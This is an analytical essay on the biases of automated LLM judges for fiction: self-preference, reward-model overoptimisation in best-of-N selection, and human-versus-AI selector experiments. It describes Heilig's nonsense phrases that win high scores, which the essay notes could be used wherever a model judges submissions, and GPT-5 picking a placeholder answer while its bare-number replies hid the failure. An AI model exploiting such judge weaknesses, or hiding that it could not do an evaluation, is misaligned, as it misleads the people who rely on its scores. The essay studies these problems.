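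The stronger models chose their own answers more often, and were usually right to. On mathematics problems where only one of the two answers was correct, Qwen2.5-72B was right about 97% of the time when it chose its own answer. But when its own answer was the wrong one, it still chose it 86% of the time. Both figures are possible because the model was seldom wrong, which also meant that its preference did little harm on average. Most of the harm was on the problems where a second opinion would have been useful.

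Stories have no correct answer, so a researcher needs another way to estimate quality before calling a judge's preference a bias. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) describes the same problem for judges that also read images. Three groups of researchers have proposed corrections.

### Gold judgments, equal-quality pairs and a baseline for bad judging

The correction in *Beyond the Surface* compares the judge's verdict on its own text with a verdict from judges that have no stake in it, called gold judgments. The bias is

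$$\text{bias} = w_{\text{judge}} - w_{\text{gold}}$$

where $w_{\text{judge}}$ is the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers its own answer, and $w_{\text{gold}}$ is the share in which the gold judges prefer that same answer. If model A chooses its own stories 70% of the time and the gold judges choose them 62% of the time, the estimated bias is eight percentage points. The gold judges were three other language models, and the researchers checked their reliability in a study with people. The weakness of this method is that any taste the judge and the gold judges share disappears in the subtraction. A magazine can avoid this by using its readers' choices as the gold judgments.

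Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, looked only at pairs of answers of roughly equal quality. Two strong models scored answers by 20 other models to 100 requests, and the researchers kept pairs whose scores differed by no more than 0.25 on a ten-point scale. They measured how often each model chose its own answer regardless of which answer came first. From this they subtracted a baseline, the rate at which the model chose one particular answer regardless of order when other models had written both answers. LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43%, for a bias of 31 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19%, against a baseline of 42%, for a bias of −23 points. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and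 three were close to neutral.

Two answers with equal scores may still differ in appeal, and the baseline averages over many models' styles. If every judge liked LongCat's style, this method would count LongCat's own liking for it as self-preference. The breakdown by task type also gives conflicting figures for the same models, so only the overall results are usable.

Poor judgment can also look like self-preference. A judge that can't tell which of two answers is better may pick its own inferior answer half the time by guessing. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by taking cases where the judge's own answer had lost and replacing it with another model's losing answer to the same question. If the judge votes for the replacement as often as it voted for its own answer, its vote doesn't depend on who wrote the answer.

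Roytburg and colleagues applied this baseline to four earlier experiments, covering 37,448 comparisons. Only 51% of the earlier findings remained statistically significant, and on average the baseline accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. One of the four was an influential 2024 study that had linked self-preference to self-recognition in news summaries. On one of its two sets of summaries, GPT-4 gave its own inferior summaries 49% of its vote, about 18 points less than it gave other models' inferior summaries. On general requests, however, Gemma 2 9B still favoured its own inferior answers by 23 points.

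None of these corrections used short stories, and their results don't carry over well from one task to another. Llama 3.3 70B, the judge in the story experiment, disfavoured its own answers by 15 points in Yang and colleagues' test. In Roytburg and colleagues' test, it favoured its own wrong answers to factual questions by 23 points, but not its wrong answers to mathematics problems. A test on the magazine's own material would therefore be a much better guide to a judge's self-preference than a published figure.

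### Detail can pass for originality

A judge may also favour machine text because it is longer. *The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality* (Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues, 2026) examined this using 1,265 ideas from 81 psychology students and 3,548 from ChatGPT-4o. The ideas came from a standard creativity test that asks for unusual uses for a shoe and a fork. Two trained people rated every idea for originality, and then three automatic raters did the same: ChatGPT-4o itself and two specialised programs, OCSAI and CLAUS, which had learned from human ratings.

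Domanti and colleagues divided the students into a more creative half and a less creative half. Human raters scored the more creative students' ideas highest, ChatGPT-4o's second and the less creative students' lowest. All three automatic raters scored ChatGPT-4o's ideas highest. The researchers then cut every response down to its core idea. In an example from earlier work, a response describing a portable Zen garden with sand, pebbles and a toothpick rake becomes "Portable Zen Garden". All three automatic raters scored the more creative students above ChatGPT-4o on these shorter versions, although for OCSAI the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The average score ChatGPT-4o gave its own ideas fell from 3.49 to 2.06 out of 5.

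The reversal is less complete than it sounds. The researchers used each automatic rater's own scores to pick the more creative half of the students, which biases the comparison in that half's favour. When the two halves are averaged, which is fairer, ChatGPT-4o now rated the students' core ideas above its own, CLAUS rated the two about equally, and OCSAI still rated the machine's higher. The human raters didn't score the core ideas, so it isn't known whether detail had influenced them as well.

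Removing the detail is a reasonable way to compare the originality of ideas in a list. But detail is part of what readers enjoy in a finished story, so a magazine that ranked stories by their plot summaries would ignore part of their appeal. It can still check whether its automated judge prefers longer or more heavily described stories than its readers do.

### How a named author changes the verdict

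AI judges tend to mark down texts that are labelled as machine-written. In *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI*, Haverals and Martin (2025) took 30 exercises from an English translation of Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells a trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles, and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. Then 556 people and 13 AI models chose which version better matched the intended style. Some saw no author labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw swapped labels.

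| Chooser | No author shown | Correct authors | Swapped authors | Effect of the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| AI models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |

The percentages are the share of choices that went to GPT-4's version, and the last column is the difference between swapped and correct authors. Both groups favoured the version they believed a person had written, but the label affected the AI models 2.5 times as much as the humans. All 13 models showed the effect, and it persisted when the labels said only "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", so Queneau's fame doesn't explain it. In a second experiment, 14 models judged one another's versions, and the effect was 25.8 points.

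One exercise forbids the letter e, and GPT-4's version broke the rule nine times. The AI models chose this version 29% of the time when it was correctly labelled and 64% when it was labelled as written by a person. GPT-4o mini praised it for "effectively omitting the letter 'e'". People chose it less often when they thought a person had written it, though only about 30 people saw each label.

Without labels, the AI models showed no preference for GPT-4's text, whereas the judge in the story experiment strongly preferred machine text. This may be because the models were asked about matching a style, which is a narrower task than being creative. They may also have recognised passages from a well-known book.

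A label can also raise or lower a score depending on the document. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) confirms the preference for human names, but it reports that Claude scored a text about chess 0.77 higher when the label named a rival model, while Gemini scored a text about an economic model 0.28 lower. A magazine can't reliably correct for this by adding a fixed number of points, but it can easily remove authors' names, filenames and other clues before the judge sees a story.

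### A test for the magazine

If the magazine takes stories from models A and B, it can test whether a judge from A's family favours A by comparing how that judge and other judges treat A's stories. Comparing how the one judge treats A and B can mislead, because A may be the better writer. When Awuni and colleagues compared how each judge treated different families' answers, the Qwen judge appeared to favour its own family by 16 points and the Yi judge didn't appear to favour its own at all. But Qwen's answers were the strongest of the four families' and Yi's the weakest. When the researchers compared how different judges treated the same family's answers, both judges showed a bias of 7.6 points towards their own family.

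The magazine should therefore keep the stories the same and change the judge. Both models write a story for each of 800 instructions, under the same word limit. The magazine removes all names and shows each pair, in both orders, to judges from A's family, B's family and a third family, C. One reader also chooses a story from each pair. With 800 reader choices in total, one choice on each of 800 pairs measures the average bias more precisely than five choices on each of 160 pairs. The results might look like this invented example.

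| Chooser | Share of pairs in which A's story wins |
|---|---|
| Judge from A's family | 64% |
| Judge from B's family | 53% |
| Judge from C's family | 57% |
| Readers | 56% |

A's judge chooses A's stories seven percentage points more often than C's judge does and eight points more often than readers do. B's judge is a poor reference because it may favour B's stories, which would lower A's share. If C's judge had also chosen A's stories 64% of the time, comparing only the two judges would show no sign of family preference and would miss that both choose A's stories more often than readers do.

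The test needs many pairs because the likely effects are small. If two judges disagree on a quarter of the pairs, the margin of error on the difference between them is about 3.5 percentage points with 800 pairs and about seven with 200. If the judge and the readers disagree on 40% of 800 pairs, the margin for that comparison is about 4.4 points.

Position bias can hide a preference or imitate one. In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, 55.4% of verdicts reversed when the answers were swapped. In an example from Żatuchin, Llama 3.1 70B seemed to favour its own product descriptions less than other models', because its choice depended on position for 72% of its own descriptions but only 26% of the others. Without those cases, the difference almost disappeared.

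A magazine with a single writing model should instead test whether the judge favours familiar text. It can use an open-weight model to calculate each story's perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is. It can then take pairs of stories on which its readers split three to two and count how often the judge picks the more predictable one. If the judge does so in 70% of these pairs and readers on average don't, it is probably pushing the shortlist towards the writing model's most ordinary work.

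### Remedies and their limits

The usual advice is to choose a judge from a different model family than the writer. This should remove the judge's preference for its own text and reduce its preference for text from related models, but it doesn't correct for tastes that models share across families. Every model in Laurito's experiment, regardless of developer, favoured GPT-4's product descriptions. A judge from another family may also judge poorly for other reasons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, performed at chance on stories by GPT models.

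Opposing biases can cancel when a panel's judges come from several model families. The research on story feedback used a majority vote for this purpose. But Awuni and colleagues found that changing the model families on the panel altered 18.5% of outcomes compared with a balanced panel. Even a balanced panel gains little if its members make the same mistakes, as the earlier calculation with correlated errors showed.

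Controlling for length makes sense when candidates differ in length, but it may not reduce family preference. It didn't in Awuni and colleagues' analysis, which also adjusted for several other factors. Style seems to matter more. According to Żatuchin's account of *Beyond the Surface*, rewriting both answers in one style reduced self-preference by a third to a half. This helps when comparing the information in the answers, but a magazine can't rewrite its stories in a neutral style and still judge the writing.

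A more practical change is to ask the judge which text is better on each of several criteria and take the majority answer. Yang and colleagues tested this on four models that strongly preferred their own writing and reduced that bias by 31.5% on average. Most of the gain came from LongCat, whose bias fell by 70%. Their criteria, such as accuracy and logic, would need replacing for fiction. Asking a judge to reason before it answers has less consistent results. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that it reduced harmful self-preference, but when measured against Roytburg and colleagues' baseline, the benefit was unreliable and some Qwen models became more biased.

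Statistical methods correct the scores after the judging. In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten models judge one another's answers and rated the models with Elo, the rating system used in chess. On one set of prompts, the models' uncorrected ratings of themselves ranged from 38% below to 90% above the ratings the other judges gave them. The researchers then trained a small neural network to adjust each judge's ratings towards the average of all ten. On a separate set of 100 prompts, this raised the average correlation with human rankings from 0.65 to 0.81. They acknowledge that the method doesn't remove a bias most of the judges share, because the average includes it. The method also ranks models over many prompts, so it would be more useful to the magazine for choosing a writing model than for choosing tomorrow's story.

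The magazine can make a simpler correction using its own test results. In the invented example, A's judge chose A's stories 64% of the time and readers chose them 56% of the time. If the judge's scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula, those percentages correspond to average score gaps of about 0.58 and 0.24, so the magazine can subtract roughly 0.33 from the score of every story by A. This roughly corrects the balance between the two writers, but it can't change the order of A's own stories. The magazine also has to repeat the test whenever it changes the judge or either writing model.

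## What happens when work is optimised to please an automated judge

A judge that ranks most stories well can still be a poor final chooser, because the magazine publishes only the story with the highest score. A story can get that score because it is very good or because the judge badly overrates it. The more candidates there are, the more likely they are to include a badly overrated one.

### How the largest errors reach the top

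In this invented example, the judge scores stories out of 10. Its error is the difference between its score and the average rating that readers would give.

| Story | Readers' rating | Judge's error | Judge's score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | +0.5 | 6.0 | |
| 2 | 7.0 | −0.5 | 6.5 | Pick when N = 4 |
| 3 | 4.0 | +1.0 | 5.0 | |
| 4 | 6.0 | −0.7 | 5.3 | |
| 38 | 8.5 | −0.5 | 8.0 | |
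| 71 | 4.0 | +5.0 | 9.0 | Pick when N = 100 |

The other 94 stories all score below 8. Among the first four stories, the judge orders five of the six pairs as readers would, and it picks the readers' favourite. Among all hundred, it picks story 71, a jumble of obscure images that readers would rate 4, over story 38, which they would rate 8.5.

In the gain formula, the winner's expected quality rises with every added candidate as long as the judge is better than chance, even if the judge makes ordinary random errors. Quality falls only if the judge's errors are rare and very large, or grow as stories become more extreme.

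Suppose one story in a hundred resembles story 71. Readers would rate these stories 1σ below average, but the judge always ranks them first. On all other stories, the judge's accuracy is 0.8. The expected quality of its pick is 0.75σ above average with four candidates and peaks at 1.05σ with about 16. With a hundred candidates it falls to 0.10σ, because the pool contains at least one overrated story on 63% of nights. With a thousand, the pick is almost always an overrated story.

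An agreement test on random pairs would probably miss the problem. Only about four of 200 pairs would include an overrated story, and the judge's expected agreement with average reader ratings would drop from 79.5% to 78.3%, well within the margin of error.

### The rise and fall of best-of-N

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall using OpenAI's GPT-3 models. Human ratings would have cost too much, so the researchers replaced human raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to written instructions, and they used most of the pairs to train other reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Each of these then picked the answer it rated highest out of n, and the gold model scored that answer.

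To measure how strongly selection changes the output, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-N selection it depends only on the number of candidates:

$$\text{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The formula follows from giving each possible answer a rank u between 0 and 1 in the judge's order. Without selection, every rank is equally likely. The rank of the best of n has density $n u^{n-1}$. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density for the winner, or log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. That average is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. It is 0.64 for four candidates, 3.6 for a hundred and 10.0 for 60,000.

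With d as the square root of this distance, the gold model's score for the pick, measured from the average unselected answer, followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation pulls it back down. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, choosing from four candidates improves quality by 0.64. The gain peaks at 1.00 with about 150 candidates and falls back to 0.66 with 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 candidates, then found that it also held for up to 60,000.

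They attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For instance, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Larger reward models and more training data both improved the quality of the pick. However, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, and training on the same data four times didn't help. A thousand reader choices may therefore be too few to train a judge, even if they are enough to test one.

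The experiment's weak point is the gold model. Gao and colleagues warn that reward models may resemble one another more than they resemble people, and that their set-up leaves out any difference between the gold model's labels and what people want.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also found a rise and fall as the number of candidates grew on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems whose answers can be checked. But the fall isn't inevitable. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four possible courses for true quality as selection gets stronger: it can keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) uses the statistics of extreme values to work out when more candidates keep helping, and reports results separately for datasets with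 and without a decline. For the magazine, the outcome depends on whether the very highest scores go to good stories or to overrated ones.

*From Curiosity to Caution* proposes a remedy based on a form of pessimism, a principle from reinforcement learning that lowers the scores of options about which there is little evidence. With this remedy, accuracy on the mathematics problems kept improving as candidates were added. The paper criticises an earlier remedy for rejecting better answers that were only slightly unusual. That risk seems greater with fiction, where the best story may also be the strangest.

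More preference data helps too, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, up to 300,000 comparisons and up to 8,192 candidates per prompt. For each amount of data they found the number of candidates that gave the best result. This peak gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Their theory gives an upper limit of

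$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where K is the allowed KL distance, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 1 and K is large, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this limit by only 37%. The theory also implies that the number of candidates should grow roughly in proportion to the relevant comparisons, since the KL distance is close to log N − 1. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well, so the exact curve is uncertain. The slow growth is much clearer, and it persisted when random noise reversed a third of the labels.

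None of these experiments used human readers of fiction. The closest result, from the LitBench follow-up, shows that a reward model ranked 64 machine-written stories poorly. It does not show whether the model's pick from 64 stories was worse than its pick from four would have been.

The magazine can use its own archive to test whether choosing from more candidates helps. For each of a hundred past nights, it takes the story the judge ranks highest among four randomly drawn candidates and the one it ranks highest among all hundred, then asks readers which they prefer without telling them which is which. If readers don't prefer the pick from a hundred, the extra candidates are wasted, and if they prefer the pick from four, the extra candidates make the selection worse. In the example with one overrated story in a hundred, the pick from four would win about two thirds of the time.

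### Nonsense with a high score

Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, looked for texts that a language model overrates. The news agency AFP describes the experiments in The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*. Heilig began with three plain sentences about a man who walks down a street in the rain and sees a surveillance camera. Heilig then made increasingly far-fetched versions by adding words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon. OpenAI's models rated the literary quality of each version out of 10 many times.

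The most extreme versions were close to meaningless. One that began "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash, eschaton pooling in existential void" received a high rating. Heilig found that the models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, consistently rated such nonsense above plainer text, even with reasoning turned on. Adding nonsense to an argument also changed how the models evaluated it, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse.

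The plain text is easy to beat, because three flat sentences about a man in the rain don't deserve a high mark for literary quality. A reader who had to find some literary ambition in one of the two texts might also choose the one with the eschaton. A harder test would compare the nonsense with good prose of the same length. Heilig also wrote the phrases deliberately, and a model that writes a hundred stories from an ordinary instruction may never produce anything like them. The experiments do show that texts resembling story 71 exist for these judges, but whether a pipeline finds them depends on how hard it searches.

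After publishing a similar experiment in August 2025, Heilig noticed that GPT had started to call some of the test phrases a "literary experiment". Heilig suspects that someone at OpenAI had modified the model to recognise them, though the published phrases might also have entered its training data by accident. Either way, a model can pass a known test and still have the underlying weakness, so a magazine that tests its own judge this way should write new nonsense each time and keep it private.

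Henry Shevlin, associate director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, who wasn't involved in the research, agrees that such phrases can short-circuit a model's judgement. But he doubts that people are "so very different", since almost every form of intelligence has blind spots. I. A. Richards's students, who praised bombast and were cold to Donne, are a fair example. So Heilig's results alone don't show that an editor would choose better. But one editor's weakness for grand phrases affects one magazine, and a colleague may not share it, whereas every copy of a model has the same weakness. Anyone who discovers a phrase that works can use it wherever that model is the judge. Shevlin says that processes with little human oversight, such as academic journals using language models to review submissions, are "ripe for exploitation".

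### Stories revised against a panel

Repeated revision optimises a story for the judge much more strongly than selection does. If scores are normally distributed, only about one story in 3.5 million scores at least 5σ above average, so no magazine would find one by generating more candidates. But if each accepted edit raises the score by just 0.05σ, a hundred edits can bring an average story to that level. Each edit builds on the last accepted version, so the story can become very different from anything the model would have written in one attempt.

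In February 2026, a participant in an internet forum presented six short stories as close to the best that AI could then write. A panel of leading language models had edited, rated, compared and debated each story hundreds of times, and models outside the panel also rated the results highly. Another participant objected that the stories read like machine prose "in a bad way" and asked what "best possible" meant if only language models had judged them.

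The stories' maker answered that they were meant to be the kind of story that language models rate as the best. They also had to include ten required elements, which the maker said almost never produces a story people enjoy, and the panel was meant to refine content and style within those limits. The maker later had the models write an almost unconstrained story, and reported that models don't rate unconstrained stories any higher.

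This is one reader's complaint about six stories, with no blind comparison, so it can't show that revision made them worse. The first drafts might have been just as bad, or the ten elements might have caused the problem. The maker's answer is still interesting, because if people greatly prefer stories without the ten elements and language models don't rate them much higher, the models are missing something that matters a great deal to readers. Approval from models outside the panel wouldn't reveal this gap, because they may judge stories the same way the panel does.

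### Many pipelines with one judge

A magazine can tolerate a judge with odd tastes if other magazines' judges have different tastes. Suppose a strange but good story has a 10% chance of acceptance at each of ten magazines. If the editors decide independently, the chance that at least one accepts it is 65%. If all ten use the same judge and it gives the same verdict each time, the chance is still 10%.

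Sharing a judge also shifts the published stories in the same direction. Suppose the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with how lyrical a story is, and each of the ten magazines publishes the judge's favourite of its own hundred candidates. The published stories are then on average 1.25 standard deviations more lyrical than the candidates, and their spread in lyricism is 0.89 times that of the candidates. If half the magazines instead used a judge whose scores had a correlation of -0.5 with lyricism, the spread across all ten would be 1.54 times that of the candidates. Most of the variety lost to a shared judge is therefore the variety that magazines with different tastes would have created, and only a little is lost within each pool.

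Direct evidence for this kind of narrowing is scarce. In *LLM Review*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) studied a related problem among AI writers that revise their work after feedback. They argue that one teacher criticising every writer can push them towards similar revisions, and that writers who keep reading each other's new drafts also converge. In their alternative, writers criticise each other's first drafts and then revise without seeing the others' revisions.

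They tested this on 100 science fiction prompts with a small Llama model. One measure was how far the stories' meaning was from that of about a thousand classic science fiction novels. A single writer scored 0.345, writers with one teacher 0.393, writers who discussed their drafts 0.435, and writers under the new method 0.441. Having one teacher gave the smallest gain of the group methods, which fits the argument, but it still scored higher than having no feedback. The difference between discussion and the new method is too small to mean much. The measure also doesn't capture variety among the new stories, since they could all differ from the classics in the same way.

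### What an editor can still rescue

If the automated judge draws up the shortlist, every story on it is one the judge rated highly. The damage is limited as long as overrated stories are rare. In the example where one candidate in a hundred is overrated, the top five usually include at most two such stories. If an editor with an accuracy of 0.8 always recognises them, and the editor's other errors are unrelated to the judge's, the expected quality of the published story rises from 0.10σ to about 2.1σ.

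The rescue fails when overrated stories fill the whole shortlist. The chance of that rises steeply with their share of the candidates.

| Share of candidates that the judge badly overrates | Chance that they fill all five places |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% |
| 2% | 5% |
| 5% | 56% |
| 10% | 98% |

When 10% of the stories are overrated, the pool still holds about 90 ordinary ones, but the editor almost never sees one. Adding candidates has a similar effect. If 1% of a thousand candidates are overrated, that makes about ten, and they fill all five shortlist places on 97% of nights. Revision can be worse, because revising every candidate against the judge may give them all the same fault. The editor then needs a way to reject the entire shortlist, or some candidates that reached it without the judge's approval.

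Even if the shortlisted stories have no obvious fault, the editor's choice adds less when they are too alike. In the earlier example of a filter and an editor, the editor's choice added 0.79σ. If the stories' spread in quality were half as large and the editor's errors stayed the same size, that choice would add only 0.26σ. Turning up the writing model's randomness may not help, because a model trained to please users can produce much the same output at every setting, according to *mode collapse*, a page on Gwern's website.

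Editors may also have come to prefer the kind of work the automated judge selects. An editor who has read five of its selections every morning for a year may no longer notice what they have in common. A newcomer who reads a few randomly drawn candidates alongside the shortlist is more likely to notice it.

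## Experiments that swap a human chooser for an automated one

An experiment to test whether a person should make the final choice would give the same candidates to a person and a program and compare the results. Few experiments come close to this, and none seems to use finished stories. In the best controlled one, people and a language model swapped roles while drawing animals, and the results partly favour automation.

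### Drawing animals by instruction

Hu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) ran 20 experiments with 737 participants for *Why Human Guidance Matters in Collaborative Vibe Coding*. Vibe coding means describing in ordinary language what a program should do and letting a model write the code. Here the code was SVG, which displays as a picture, and the aim was to copy a reference picture of an animal, such as a cat or a shark.

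Each drawing develops over 15 steps. An instructor looks at the reference and the current drawing and asks for a change, such as a longer neck, and GPT-5 rewrites the code. From the third step on, a selector first compares the newest drawing with the one before it and keeps whichever looks more like the reference. The instructor then works from that version, so the selector can undo a bad change.

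In human-led chains, people did both jobs, with a different participant at each step. In AI-led chains, GPT-5 did both. Each kind had 30 chains, three for each of ten animals. GPT-5 wrote the code in all of them. Afterwards, 120 other people rated how similar the drawings were to the reference, from 1 to 7.

The human-led and AI-led drawings started about equal. The human-led ones then improved while the AI-led ones got worse, and over the last three steps they averaged 2.70 and 1.68, respectively. Even the human-led drawings were crude copies, since a score of 3 means only "slightly similar". Ten participants who each completed whole chains alone did about as well, so the human advantage didn't depend on having many people in a chain.

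### Swapping only the selector

Human-led and AI-led chains differ in both jobs, so Hu and colleagues also swapped one job at a time. Some other chains had no selector, so every change stayed. The table gives the average similarity over the last three steps.

| Instructor | No selector | Human selector | GPT-5 selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.26 | 2.70 | 2.88 |
| GPT-5 | 1.68 | 2.27 | 1.68 |

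When people gave the instructions, selection clearly helped: human-led chains scored 0.44 points lower without it. Chains with GPT-5 as the selector scored 0.18 points higher than fully human-led ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. The test also appears to count the last three drawings of a chain as independent, although each is a revision of an earlier one. Counting each chain once gives a rough range of −0.3 to 0.6 points for the true difference, so people may have been slightly better selectors than GPT-5 or noticeably worse ones. Hu and colleagues conclude that it works best for people to give instructions and AI to select, which is reasonable for this task because it saves work without a measurable loss.

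When GPT-5 gave the instructions, the result reversed, and a human selector raised the score by 0.59 points compared with GPT-5 selecting. GPT-5's selection was no better than having no selector. The human-GPT-5 comparison includes only ten chains with a human selector, and the same rough calculation puts the human advantage between just above zero and 1.1 points. An advantage is therefore likely, but its size is uncertain.

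The result that favours an automated selector comes from chains in which people guided every step. The human selector was worth keeping when a model guided the steps. The magazine is closer to this second case, because nobody guides its individual stories as the model writes them.

In fully human-led chains, people kept the newest drawing 66% of the time. Human selectors kept only 34% of the drawings that followed GPT-5's instructions, and GPT-5 kept only 38% of those that followed human instructions. Even so, the chains in which GPT-5 selected and people gave the instructions ended up at least as good as the human-led ones, probably because people kept proposing useful changes.

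The model's role mattered more than its share of the work. In another experiment, GPT-5 made the selections and gave the instructions at a random quarter of the steps, and people did both at the rest. Those chains averaged 2.23, well below the 2.88 average for chains in which GPT-5 made every selection but gave no instructions.

### Why GPT-5's selection helped people but not GPT-5

One likely explanation is that GPT-5 made the same mistakes when instructing and when selecting. If it overrates elaborate fur, its instructions will call for it and it will select the drawing that has it. In the earlier calculation, a second automated judge with the same errors as the first also added nothing. People make different mistakes, so a person and GPT-5 can each catch some of the other's.

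GPT-5's ratings of the finished drawings support this explanation, because a selector can't stop a decline in quality that it doesn't detect. On average, GPT-5 scored the drawings about two points higher than people did. Over all the steps, people rated the human-led drawings 0.68 points above the AI-led ones, while GPT-5's ratings of the two groups differed by only 0.06 points. In the early steps, GPT-5 rated the AI-led drawings 0.34 points higher, while people rated the two groups equally.

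But people compared two pictures, whereas GPT-5 read the code of two drawings without seeing them. When GPT-5 saw only the pictures in both of its jobs, AI-led chains reached about 2.1. They still didn't improve from step to step, but they ended much closer to the 2.27 achieved with a human selector. Part of the human selectors' advantage may have been that they could see the drawings. Giving GPT-5 both the code and the picture lowered the score to about 1.45.

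In one variant, GPT-5 also had to explain each selection. Hu and colleagues print two of these explanations. In both, GPT-5 says it can't evaluate the drawings because neither one displayed, and it names option 1 as a placeholder. In the main experiments it replied with only a number, so nobody would have noticed the same failure. That failure can't have happened every time, since GPT-5's selections improved the chains that people instructed. Still, a magazine should occasionally ask its automated judge for reasons, if only to check that it received the stories.

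### How far the result applies to stories

The selector and the raters in these chains had the same reference picture to compare with the drawings, so they answered almost the same question. A new story has no such reference. An automated judge that can tell which drawing looks more like a given giraffe may still be poor at telling which of two ghost stories is better, and LLM judges have often done little better than guessing when comparing pairs of machine-written texts. The result applies more directly to creative work with a strict brief, such as choosing the illustration that best matches a written description.

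The selector also had only two options, and the next instructor might repair a badly chosen drawing. The magazine's chooser has to pick from five stories. These can be compared in pairs, but no later step can correct the final choice.

The participants were all ordinary UK residents recruited online. They are suitable judges of whether a drawing resembles a panda, but the choice of judges matters much more for open-ended taste, since trained writers and general readers sometimes have opposite preferences between texts.

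The results also depend on the model. Hu and colleagues ran most of the experiments with GPT-5 between November 2025 and February 2026. AI-led chains averaged 1.68 with GPT-5, 1.81 with Gemini 3 Pro and 2.25 with Claude Opus 4.5 as both instructor and selector. None of the three improved over the steps, but human-led chains led by less than half a point with Claude, compared with about one point with GPT-5. Later models may have closed that gap. Because these tests changed the instructor and the selector together, they don't show whether Claude was a better selector or just gave better instructions.

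### Where one person's work changed the stories most

The story chains of Li and colleagues show where one person's contribution had the most effect in an otherwise automatic pipeline, although nobody chose from a shortlist.

Each chain had a plan, a draft and two rounds of review and revision. The researchers collected 427 story versions from chains with 333 human contributors, and 227 other people rated them. Raters gave all-AI stories higher creativity scores than all-human ones, 5.10 compared with 4.35 out of 7, but the all-AI chains were much less diverse, at 0.19 compared with 0.53.

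| Human role in an AI chain | Diversity of the final stories |
|---|---|
| Reviewing | 0.21 |
| Writing the draft | 0.28 |
| Planning | 0.36 |
| Revising | 0.40 |

Planning raised diversity without a detectable loss of creativity. Revising raised diversity most, but its stories had the lowest average creativity of the four roles. Reviewing barely changed diversity, and its stories had the highest average creativity. The creativity differences were not statistically significant, so the diversity results are much more reliable.

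Human plans had a lasting effect because the AI stages kept most of their content. Diversity fell by 0.04 between the first draft and the final version when a person had planned the story, and by 0.08 when a person had written the draft. In all-AI chains, the model mostly paraphrased or elaborated what was already there, while people in all-human chains more often removed parts of the plot or turned them into something else.

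A chooser has more control than a reviewer, because the pipeline has to publish whatever the chooser picks, while a reviser can ignore a reviewer's comments. The weak effect of reviewing therefore doesn't show that human choice is also weak. Choosing can't add variety to a shortlist, though. If all five shortlisted stories are about a lonely lighthouse keeper, the editor can only pick the best one, but a person who writes a different plan for each night's stories can prevent the problem. The drawing experiments also suggest that people contribute most by setting the direction. Replacing the human instructor with GPT-5 lowered scores by 0.43 points with a human selector and by 1.20 with GPT-5 as selector.

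These chains used GPT-4 Turbo, an old model. Newer models may follow a reviewer's comments more closely or produce more varied stories on their own. The raters were again ordinary readers.

### Gemini in the artist's place

In evolutionary art, selection is most of the artist's work, so automating it is a more drastic change. Banarse and colleagues had Gemini pick the forms in William Latham's system, guided by a target such as a chicken or the head of a fly.

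Given several images at once, Gemini tended to choose the earliest ones, so the researchers tried six ways of arranging the images and instructions. The best arrangement repeated the instructions at the beginning and end and labelled every image, but image order still affected the choice whenever there were more than two images.

They therefore switched to two-way comparisons. The system divides each generation of 16 forms into eight random pairs, Gemini picks one from each pair, and the eight winners survive along with one mutated copy of each. After 200 rounds, several runs had produced recognisable versions of their targets. Random pairing doesn't remove a preference for the first image, but it should prevent any particular shape from benefiting every time.

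Gemini's preferences for certain shapes caused more trouble. When the target was a diatom, a microscopic alga with a delicate glassy shell, Gemini kept picking spiky balls that looked like sea urchins. In other runs, it favoured tight spirals like fossil ammonites, which then couldn't develop legs or a head. Even a small bias can have this effect over many rounds. If half the forms are spiky and Gemini picks the spiky one in 55% of mixed pairs, about 95% of the forms will be spiky after 29 rounds, ignoring chance and new mutations. The same bias would hardly matter in a single choice between two finished pieces. To counter it, every 20 rounds the system decides two of the eight pairs by a simple measure of visible detail, which lets in forms that Gemini might have rejected.

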